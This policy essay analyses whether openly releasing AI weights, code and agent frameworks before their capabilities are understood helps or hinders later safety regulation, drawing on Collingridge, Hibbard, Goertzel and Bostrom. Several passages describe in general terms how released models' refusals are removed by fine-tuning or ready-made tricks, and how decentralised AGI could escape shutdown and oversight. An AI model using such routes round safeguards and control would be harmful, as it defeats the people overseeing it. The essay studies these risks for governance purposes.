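# Does open release of AI software before its capabilities are clear make later safety regulation easier or harder?

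## What counts as open release, and what does a regulator need?

Open release means publishing AI software so that anyone can download, run, change and share it. University and government researchers shared code freely in the 1950s and 1960s. Companies later restricted and sold it, and in the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman started the GNU Project to restore software that users could read and alter. AI developers inherited the practice and much of its vocabulary, but the vocabulary doesn't suit AI well. An AI system has more separable parts than a word processor, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma therefore argue that policymakers should judge each component separately instead of asking whether a system is open or closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier made a similar division in *Strategic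 Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishing openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Five kinds of published material matter to a government that may want to write safety rules later: source code, model weights, agent frameworks, safety components and information about capabilities.

### What a developer can publish

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. Where programmers have written out a system's behaviour by hand, the code is nearly the whole system, and a recipient with a suitable computer can run it and rebuild it. A modern language model's code sets out how to train or run the model, but what the model has learned is stored separately, in its weights. Turning training code into a working model takes data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an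 expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few developers supply the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a fuller release, a Swiss model trained only on public datasets, whose makers published its weights, training code and evaluation code.

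Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them, plus a little code to run them, has the working model without paying for its training. They can use it in private, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and publish the altered version.

The main obstacle to running released models is hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what it takes to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 405 gigabytes, and the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 in early 2025 before servers and electricity. At the original two bytes, it needs eleven. Fine-tuning every parameter takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. By the same arithmetic, a model with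 a trillion parameters needs thirteen H100s just to hold its weights at one byte each. However, users can rent chips by the hour, and Solaiman and colleagues also point to a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that has only eight billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. They argue more generally that available software is not always usable. A regulator who counts downloads will overestimate how many people can run the largest models, and may underestimate how widely the small ones spread.

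Agent frameworks are the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. A framework runs on an ordinary computer but does nothing without a model, which the user either downloads or reaches over the internet. Publishing a good framework can therefore raise what existing models accomplish although nobody has touched the models themselves. For that reason Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, tell developers to repeat the relevant safety tests whenever a model's tools or agent abilities change materially. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.)

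Safety components include goal structures, which define a system's aims and derive smaller aims from them; self-monitoring, which records, checks or limits the system's behaviour; and testing tools. A recipient can read these parts, look for mistakes, build them into another system or delete them. A goal structure has no effect without a compatible system around it, and a testing tool needs a model to test and someone who can interpret the scores. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) treated the goal system as something engineers would design, and wanted it to be stable and hierarchical. They were writing about OpenCog, their open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual tasks at about human level or above.

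In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed releasing the code for a system's objective, the thing it tries to maximise, but not the code that does the maximising. Outsiders could then judge whether the objective was acceptable without getting the code needed to pursue it. She thought it would be extremely unsafe to release everything needed to run an AGI before testing it extensively.

Information about capabilities covers test results, documentation and reports of failures. Readers need the expertise to understand it, but they don't have to run any software. Publishing it still carries some risk, because technical detail that lets a scientist reproduce a result can help an attacker do the same. A developer can publish this information without releasing the system, or release a model's weights with almost no test results.

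### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, whether or not its training code and data are. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several steps between a fully private model and a fully open one, such as access through a chat application or access that lets customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The biggest change for safety law comes when the weights leave the provider's computers.

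Until a model's weights are released, the provider can check who its users are, watch for abuse, limit or cut off an account, and alter the model for everyone at once. Afterwards it can offer a corrected version, but it cannot make people switch. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has stored the file can post it again. Tse and colleagues stress that the owner of a hosted model can still release its weights later, but nobody can reverse that release.

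Hosting a model limits what outsiders can learn about it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as passing text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and filters, before returning an answer. An outside tester cannot tell which part of that procedure produced a given result, and the provider may change any part without notice. Hosting also does not guarantee control. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's own service can override its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, and if someone steals the weights, the provider loses control altogether. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind was known as of December 2025.

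### When capabilities are clear

A capability is clear when somebody has tried hard to draw it out and has measured the result. This process, called elicitation, is harder than asking a model questions and marking its answers. Testers improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it work for hours, and train it further on the task. Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs set only a lower bound on how dangerous an open-weight model can become. To find the most that a capable recipient could get out of the weights, testers have to attack the model's safeguards themselves and measure what remains.

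How much a recipient could get out of a model depends on their skill and resources. The same framework sorts recipients into four tiers. Ordinary users leave the model unchanged and rely on ready-made tricks for getting past refusals. Skilled developers fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. An open release reaches all four tiers at once, and the upper tiers can do the difficult work and then pass the altered model to the lower ones.

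Further training can quickly change what a model can do. The French company Mistral gave Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, three weeks of extra training that raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, then published the weights in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can now train the model further for any purpose they choose.

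Clarity is thus a matter of degree, and assessments become outdated as tools improve. A model's capabilities can reasonably be called clear at release if competent testers have measured them in the areas where a failure would be severe, testing the model on its own, with current tools, and after deliberate attempts to retrain it for harm. Such tests can still miss some capabilities.

### The five requirements of a regulator

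A government that wants to make safety rules for AI software, and to enforce them, needs five things.

1. It needs knowledge of the software. Officials who want to stop AI systems from helping criminals break into hospital networks must first find out which systems can do it. At present policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
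2. It needs a workable legal definition. A law about AGI has to let a court tell an AGI from a call-centre chatbot. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could write such a test, and noted that a workshop of a dozen specialists had failed to settle on one.
3. It needs a responsible party. Suppose one company publishes a model, a hobbyist strips out its safeguards and a fraudster uses the result to empty bank accounts. Somebody has to answer for the loss, and the law in most places has no settled view on who.
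4. It needs a way to correct or withdraw the software. A carmaker can call in every car with a faulty brake, and the provider of a hosted model can do the equivalent in an afternoon.
5. It needs political consent. Legislators have to pass the rule, and the people under it have to put up with it. Ten thousand small firms that run on a free model will fight a law that takes the model away.

A serious gap in any one of these can make the other four useless. For example, a precise definition achieves little if there is no company or person a court can hold to account, and officials can't use a recall power if they never learn that anything is wrong.

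A single release can make one of the requirements easier to meet and another harder, as an invented case shows. A company named Larch publishes the weights of a strong coding model. Within a month a university laboratory, which needed nobody's permission, fine-tunes the model and discovers that it can break into a common brand of hospital scheduling software. The laboratory shows its method to the regulator, whose staff repeat the experiment. If Larch had hosted the model instead, the regulator might have had only the company's word for what it could do. By now, however, 60,000 people have downloaded the weights. The regulator orders Larch to take the file down and Larch obeys, but the downloaded copies remain. With a hosted model, Larch could have blocked the behaviour for every user that same evening, provided that somebody had noticed it.

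Real oversight is less complete than in the story. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that public platforms such as Hugging Face help officials see who develops open models and when new variants appear, but not who fine-tunes a model privately. Timing also matters, because if Larch had given the laboratory access before publishing, the regulator would have had the finding while a remedy was still possible. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI did roughly this with its model GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then widened hosted access, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations.

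### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the conflict between learning about a technology and keeping control of it. He wrote that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his explanation that early control of a technology fails because too little "can be known about its harmful social consequences", and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have foreseen smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Seventy years later everyone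 knew about the smog, but so much else had developed around the car that it was hard to change.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this advice. Keeping a technology correctable takes money and time, and nobody can judge whether that is worthwhile without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said people could not know early on. Croy thought that foresight is a matter of degree. A planner in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car far better than a planner in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. By the same reasoning, the effects of an AI model that closely resembles last year's models are easier to predict than those of the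 first system of a new kind.

Open release may alter both halves of the dilemma. On knowledge, it lets thousands of outsiders examine a system early, so the need for a rule may become clear sooner. But it also moves much of the use onto private machines, where neither the developer nor the government can observe it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the harm. Open release will quickly expose a flaw that any researcher can reproduce in a laboratory, but a pattern of quiet misuse may show up sooner in the records of a company that hosts the system.

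Regulators of AI also have a form of advance warning that the officials of 1908 lacked. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Tests on today's leading closed models therefore give a rough preview of what anyone will be able to download some four to seven months later. That is little time for a legislature, and there is no preview if a developer openly releases a model that matches or exceeds the best closed ones.

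Open release has a sharper effect on control. In Collingridge's example, the car gradually became hard to change as other technologies came to depend on it. Published weights cannot be recalled within days of release, when hardly anybody relies on them yet, so regulators lose one kind of easy control on the day of release rather than decades later. Dependence then builds up as usual and makes control harder still. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology in use gather around it and obstruct later controls.

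Openness could also make AI software less entrenched. Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping options open and managing entrenchment. He argues that a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few large ones. A hospital that can choose among a dozen open models may find it easier to drop an unsafe one than a hospital tied to a single provider. The dilemma is also more serious for some components than others. If a developer publishes a faulty testing tool, it can issue a better one, and most users have good reason to switch, but someone who wants a model for its dangerous abilities has no such reason to give up the old weights.

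## Why publish AI software early?

The case for publishing AGI software early comes from open-source developers, who began making it years before legislators took an interest in language models. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for it on political grounds in 2008. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building OpenCog, gave different reasons in 2012, which Goertzel reworked in 2026. Only Hibbard argues at any length that openness will help governments make rules. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments could stop AGI and wanted to improve the odds that it would turn out well.

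### Designers as humanity's agents

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard first argues that new laws are needed. He expected people to build machines far more intelligent than humans within the century. He thought that under present legal and economic systems, these machines would do every job more efficiently than people, enrich their owners and leave nearly everyone else with no income. He expected people to object and demand changes, including limits on AI design.

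To explain how to get good rules, Hibbard compared AI designers, and those who control their budgets, to legislators and company directors. Legislators act for voters and directors act for shareholders, but either may serve themselves instead. The usual protection is transparency, which lets the people represented see what their agents decide and in what circumstances. Hibbard argued that because AI designers' and funders' work will affect everybody, they represent humanity "whether they like it or not". Once law and public opinion recognise this, he argued, preventing corruption will require transparency, which "includes an open source design for AI".

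That last step is the weak one, because a government could make AI developers disclose their aims, test results and internal decisions, or let inspectors in, without making them publish the software. Shareholders, similarly, are entitled to see a company's accounts but not its blueprints. For a modern model, the software may even be less informative than these disclosures, since citizens cannot learn from billions of numerical weights why a company trained the model as it did. Hibbard's step is easier to accept for the kind of system he had in mind, whose design people could read.

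He also argued against keeping AI secret, as nuclear and biological weapons are. An elite that controls such weapons has good reason not to use them, he argued, because it would wreck the economy and lose its legitimacy. An elite with a superintelligent AI could use it without either consequence, gain power by doing so, and stop others from building their own. The programmer Jeremy Howard raised a similar worry in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June. Howard objected that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while, by his account, planning to obstruct others who tried the same. He wanted AI self-improvement to be open and as democratic as possible.

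The worry is reasonable, but regulation is an alternative to universal release. A regulator that can inspect and restrain a company also limits what its owners can do with a private superintelligence. Hibbard trusted democratic governments a good deal, so he had little reason to rule out regulation.

### A cooperative tone

Hibbard's most direct claim about regulation is that open designs would help set a tone of cooperation rather than competition in what he expected to be a fierce political debate, because the public would see that they, and experts they trust, had a part in the decisions. He was puzzled by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on safe AGI. Yudkowsky insisted that AI must obey strict design constraints, yet had expressed contempt for politics, and Hibbard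 asked who would enforce the constraints if not governments.

Hibbard's evidence for the cooperative tone came from his own experience. In 1989 he released Vis5D, a program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions, and none of his fears about open release came true. Users were generous and the mailing lists had no flame wars, while users of a proprietary system in his department were mistrustful. Hibbard called this evidence anecdotal. It is also a poor match for AI, because hardly anybody has a motive to misuse such a program or to lobby a parliament about it.

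AI politics has been less friendly, according to *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) by thezvi, a commentator who wants stronger safety rules. He says open-source advocates attacked a bill on catastrophic risk, calling it an attempt to kill open source, and did not change their minds when told that it put no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on closed laboratories. This is one side's account of its opponents, but it suggests that people who build on open software acquire interests of their own and may treat any AI law as a threat to them, a possibility Hibbard left out.

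### Is there plenty of time?

Hibbard's political approach needs time to work, and he expected to have it. Some of his contemporaries feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI that reaches human level improves itself too fast for anyone to react. He replied that progress would stay gradual up to human level. The public would have "plenty of time" to get used to weaker systems, such as voice assistants and household robots, and would start to think seriously about what was coming. Even a human-level AI might then need years or decades to learn from the world before its intelligence exploded. He expected democratic governments, which control more technology than any other institution, to win the race with an open design during that time.

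Part of this forecast came true. People encountered weaker systems first, and legislators responded, though slowly. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law, until September 2025. That 34-month gap is far longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

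Capabilities have also grown quickly. METR, a testing organisation, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours in early 2026, and the commentary *AI 157 Burn the Boats* treated the result as a sign that progress was faster than expected. This is not a hard takeoff, but Hibbard's argument requires politics to keep up with the technology, and even gradual progress can move faster than legislation. His prediction about governments has been less accurate, since private companies, not states, build the leading models.

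The same premise supports his reply to the most obvious objection, that open designs will help malicious and incompetent people build harmful AIs. He said that benign and competent people must out-compete them and then use their own AIs to prevent the harmful ones. This works only if the better-resourced side stays ahead and has time to act.

### Would a ban fail anyway?

Goertzel and Pitt argued that a state almost certainly could not stop AGI development. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is close. The term refers to the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957.

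After a Sputnik moment, they argued, everyone would see the benefits of AGI. Some countries might ban work on it, but others would continue and gain a larger lead with each month of negotiation. Inspectors would struggle to catch cheating, because AGI research doesn't leave a physical trace as a nuclear test does. The only exception they allowed was a long technical bottleneck after the Sputnik moment, which might give diplomats time to write treaties. They also thought a leaky ban could be worse than none, since it would move the work to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics.

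Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban before the Sputnik moment was no more likely, because ordinary AI would already be profitable and officials could not distinguish it from early AGI. Wall Street would not give up its trading systems, nor would the US military give up its planning software. They found no good example of a rich country slowing a vaguely defined, profitable and widely used technology because of speculative long-term risks. Nuclear power came closest, but it was clearly defined, posed immediate dangers and was confined to a single sector.

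No major AI power has banned AGI research, so the forecast has been correct so far. But it has several gaps as a reason to publish.

The argument concerns bans, but most safety rules are not bans. A government can require tests, incident reports or insurance while development continues. California passed SB 53 nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, which is as good a candidate as any for the Sputnik moment. The difficulty of defining "AGI" also affects milder laws, but only those that depend on the word.

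People can be pessimistic about governments and still oppose publication, as Yudkowsky did. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he said that he had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down progress in computing, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route". He concluded that humanity had a technical problem to solve, and he did not want AGI designs made public in the meantime. Even if others will build dangerous AI regardless, helping them build it sooner can make matters worse.

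Governments also have options between banning AGI and doing nothing while it spreads. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes a proposal by researchers with the Institute for Law & AI called "radical optionality", under which governments invest now in the tools they may need if powerful AI becomes disruptive. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. A government following this advice can wait to decide whether it will ever restrict AGI, but it must still be able to do so later. Each irrevocable release of a capable system leaves it with fewer measures that would work.

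### Secrets and who keeps them

Goertzel and Pitt's other reasons for openness are about trust. They were sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also thought no closed group can be confident that its leaders won't be corrupted, that an outside power won't seize its work by force, or that a member won't defect to a rival for money, power or spite.

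Secrecy isn't a guarantee, because the software may be stolen. But that risk doesn't settle the comparison between secrecy and publication, since a theft would give the software to one more party, possibly a bad one, while publication gives it to everyone.

Goertzel and Pitt were less worried about misuse than one might expect. Detailed knowledge of many dangerous technologies was already public, and terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because few of their members could turn published science into working devices. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends. It depends on engineering skill being scarce, and a capable AI model supplies some of that skill, so the protection may not hold once such a model is released.

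They declined to argue rigorously that open development is safer and called their preference for it intuitive. They also acknowledged qualitative arguments on the other side and wrote that neither approach is a panacea. The paper therefore doesn't demonstrate that openness makes AGI safe or easier to regulate.

### Starting while the tools are slow

The most original argument in Goertzel and Pitt's paper is that serious work should begin early, while progress is slow enough for ethical theory to develop alongside AGI and for researchers to revise their ideas at each stage. Computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same AGI concept will take longer to develop today than in ten years.

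Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI takes 100 units of work, and a team can do two units a year in the 2010s, four a year in the 2020s and eight a year in the 2030s. If the team starts in 2010, it has done 60 units by 2030 and finishes in 2035. If it starts in 2020, it finishes in the middle of 2037. Starting early gives ethicists 25 years with partly built systems instead of seventeen and a half, but AGI also arrives two and a half years sooner. Either way, the last 40 units, when the systems are most dangerous, take only five years.

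So an early start can both increase the time for study and shorten the wait. Which matters more depends on how much people can learn from early systems. Goertzel was optimistic about this in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He proposed that researchers build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and form a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, and might pause.

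The plan is attractive, and the knowledge it would produce could help a regulator a lot. But a pause must still be possible after the experiments. If developers have published each early system, anyone who disagrees with a collective decision to pause can continue from the last release. Goertzel saw part of this danger. He wrote that "nasty people" might take the early systems and either misuse them or rush ahead to a superhuman AGI, and he worried about this more than about a hard takeoff.

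The timing argument also supports starting early more than it supports publishing, because a closed laboratory could begin just as soon. Publication lets outside ethicists study the work, but it also lets outside engineers speed it up, which was always part of the plan. In March 2009, the project's home page, *The Open Cognition Project*, gave OpenCog's long-term goal as the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", including tools for AGI safety. Goertzel has since defended faster, decentralised development in a recorded debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

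### Many readers, and the history of OpenCog

Hibbard and Goertzel both expected outsiders to find mistakes. Hibbard came to this view through a dispute between Yudkowsky and the researcher Shane Legg. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed, while Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard sided with Legg, reasoning that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. Without a guarantee, he thought, the next best thing is to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. He added that even if someone did produce a proof, proofs often contain errors, and publication is the best way to find them.

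Goertzel and Pitt quoted Linus's law, a saying among programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The law applies only when enough people examine the code, and OpenCog's history is a test of how easily a project can attract them.

OpenCog grew out of Goertzel's earlier commercial systems. His company, Novamente, released large parts of its code in 2008, and Novamente and the Singularity Institute supplied the seed money. That January the institute paid for one full-time engineer and for part-time work by Joel Pitt. Google paid eleven students to write code for the project that summer, and thirty people came to a developers' meeting in October. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute.

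The partnership did not last, and within four years a shared concern for safety had led OpenCog's two founding sponsors to opposite policies. By Goertzel's account, the partnership weakened when Michael Vassar took over the institute's leadership from Tyler Emerson. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title. By 2012 he and Pitt were reporting that the institute preferred closed approaches to AGI. Goertzel traced the disagreement to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He found the premises unconvincing, but to anyone who accepted them, publishing AGI code could only add to the danger.

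The project also never attracted many outside developers. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel says the project "pretty much failed at the 'large community' part" because the software was hard to use, it had no simple demonstrations to attract newcomers, and few developers cared about AGI at the time. Around 2020, several people on the project decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch as Hyperon. A small group did that work in what the paper calls a "somewhat insular manner", although they published the code.

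Public records fit this account. A notice on OpenCog's original code repository declares it obsolete, warns that some tests fail and some code won't compile, and describes the contents as "very far from" AGI. The developers had moved the parts they still cared about elsewhere, so the notice doesn't cover the whole project. The most important of those parts is AtomSpace, the database at the centre of the system. Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects, counted three contributors to AtomSpace in the year to January 2026, up from one the year before. They made 2,807 recorded changes between them, but three people are too few for the wide review that Linus's law describes.

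On the code-sharing site GitHub, where users award stars to projects they like, OpenCog's page shows 915 stars and 248 copies for AtomSpace. Ecosyste.ms' *trueagi-io/hyperon-experimental* records 163 stars and 59 copies for Hyperon's main code in February 2025, and Open Hub lists thirteen active contributors. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has far more stars. Figures in Trendshift's *Fragmentation Index* (2026) imply that it had roughly 110,000 of the 873,000 stars across 1,310 agent projects in the February ranking. Stars measure attention, though, rather than careful reading of the code.

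OpenCog found some users, and its developers list robots, a financial system and genomics research among its applications. Hyperon is still under development. The ASI Alliance, a group of organisations that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced a version called Alpha 1 in 2025, and Goertzel said there was "still work to be done". According to the project's forum, regular developers can use Hyperon, though the framework is "still early-stage".

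All this counts against the idea that good practice spreads because somebody has published it. OpenCog's developers had thought about safety and released their code very early, but over more than fifteen years most of the field moved to language models built on other principles. Developers adopt software that does something they want. Code too weak to be dangerous is therefore also likely to be too weak to attract many users or reviewers, while code capable enough to attract them may be risky to release. Popular open-weight models do get plenty of scrutiny, so the premise that published code attracts many readers may well hold for them, but that scrutiny comes after the release.

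OpenCog's obscurity also limits what it can show about harm. Its release caused no known disaster, but hardly anyone was using it.

### Goertzel's seven conditions

By 2026, AI systems were helping to build their successors. Anthropic wanted to preserve the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, with checks that every laboratory had really stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead and defensive capabilities to grow faster than offensive ones. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel replies to both companies that neither openness nor closure is safe in itself. He argues that the safer choice depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges, and that Hyperon meets them best when it runs on ASI:Chain, a blockchain network that spreads the work over many owners' computers.

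| Condition | Goertzel's question | His answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Will the first AGI need a giant computer that is easy to monitor? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people tell what the system is doing, and whether it has rewritten itself? | Yes, they can read its chains of reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but a readable system is easier to watch |
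| Forkability | Can someone run a useful copy alone? | Not easily, because much of the value is in the shared network |
| Lead-scaling | Does a large joint effort stay ahead of breakaway groups? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster |
| Offence and defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Often defenders, but not where harm is irreversible |
| Stewardship | Do those in charge want what is good for people, and are they competent? | A collective with constitutional limits, if nobody captures it |

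This is a narrower case for openness than the one Goertzel made in 2012. He rejects an "uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights" because a lone user can turn such a model to any purpose and nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. Most open releases of language models fit that description, so a company that publishes the weights of an ordinary model can't claim his support on safety grounds.

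He also names three weaknesses in his own case. First, some harms favour the attacker and cannot be undone. A small group might be able to design a devastating bioweapon with an AGI one-tenth as capable as the shared network. The attackers would need an advantage only in that field, while the defenders would have to detect and contain attacks in every field. This is also a serious problem for Hibbard, who relied on the good side being stronger overall. Second, a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it. Third, wealthy participants might capture the network's government, a problem he calls live and unsolved.

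The most important condition for a regulator is whether AGI development has a chokepoint, such as a need for giant machines. Goertzel accepts that if AGI needs such machines, governments could in principle monitor and limit it, and there is a real choice between locking it down and letting it spread. Leading models are still very expensive to develop, so by his own test that choice exists today. He expects it to disappear once Hyperon, or something like it, reaches AGI on ordinary hardware, and he says nobody could then enforce Anthropic's pause. He is now building a system that would help fulfil his 2012 prediction that governments would be unable to control AGI.

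If the system worked as Goertzel describes, officials could read its reasoning, which they can't do with today's language models. But they would have much more trouble finding someone to hold responsible or a machine to switch off. Goertzel proposes instead that the network have its own constitution, with limits on what its members may do together. He describes this as a design goal rather than a guarantee, and a government that accepted it in place of its own powers would be relying on rules the participants had written for themselves.

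## Why wait until its capabilities are clear?

Hibbard and Goertzel wanted openness partly because they feared that a small group would monopolise AGI. Bostrom took the same danger seriously, but he thought openness could also use up the time a careful developer needs to make a powerful system safe. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly, and he called his conclusions tentative.

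He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design an extremely advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such an AI to use it for the common good. In the near term he favoured almost any increase in openness, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. He worried about the last stages of a race to build an AI more capable than people.

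### What a lead is for

When developers share algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected sharing to bring more developers close to the front of AI development and to narrow the gap between first and second place.

That gap matters because some safety work may have to come last. Suppose, as in his example, that building and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind a rival that skipped it. The more rivals near the front, the more likely one of them is to skip the work, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

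A lead also lets a developer accept a worse product. Safety might require an AI that runs a hundred times slower or lacks some abilities. A developer far ahead can tolerate this for a while, perhaps until somebody finds a method of control that sacrifices less performance, but in a close race it would lose first place.

Developers now describe this pressure themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic had earlier pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if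 competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that a close race discourages pausing. However, several of Anthropic's main rivals also keep their best models closed, so it is weak evidence of how much open release intensifies the race.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the same pressure in volunteers. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end, and those who fell behind tended to turn to the unsafe option. The data did not support the researchers' planned comparison between risk levels. The main result suggests that open release could either reduce or increase unsafe development, because shared code helps a straggler catch up but also makes the leader easier to overtake.

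A government can restore the option to pause by making every developer stop at once, so that none needs a lead over the others. But the rule has to cover every developer near the frontier, and open code puts more developers there, in more countries. Bostrom noted that openness about what systems can do helps a government see when and where to step in, whereas publishing the science and code may spread the work too widely for a government to take it over. He was discussing nationalisation, but the same difficulty applies to ordinary regulation.

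### Speed, monopoly and outside help

Openness may also bring advanced AI sooner, though Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. Whether it is good depends on whom one cares about. Faster progress helps people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before benefiting, but it leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom reasoned that safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so extra openness speeds up other AI research more than theirs.

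Shared code makes it less likely that one developer will get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of AI for itself, as Hibbard hoped, but it can also give very small groups a chance of building AI. In Bostrom's simple model, an AI requires several key ideas, and a large team is more likely than a lone researcher to find each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any given idea in time and a team of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, it is less than seven times as likely. A regulator that used to watch a few large laboratories would then have to watch small ones too, unless the last step still took a lot of computing power.

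Bostrom doubted that having many AIs of similar strength would keep each one in check, as some people hope, because AIs built from the same published code may share the same flaw and fail together. And if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, each additional holder of a powerful AI adds to the danger.

Outsiders can make AI safer, though. Developers get more objective feedback about whether a system works than about whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety, and people outside the project may correct them. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety for its own sake, since they have less to gain from a more powerful product. An exceptionally careful group might lose by letting less careful people in, but Bostrom pointed out that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful whether or not they are.

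### A separate verdict for each kind of openness

Bostrom considered openness about safety methods and risk analysis "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from one another's success have less reason to skimp on safety. He was less sure about openness in science and source code, which he thought was helpful early in AI's development and risky near the end. Sharing data sets raises similar issues, as well as privacy concerns.

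Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race between developers. Bostrom cites a simple model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which developers take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh with the opposite result. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. Governments can act before this disagreement is settled by requiring developers to give test results to officials in confidence.

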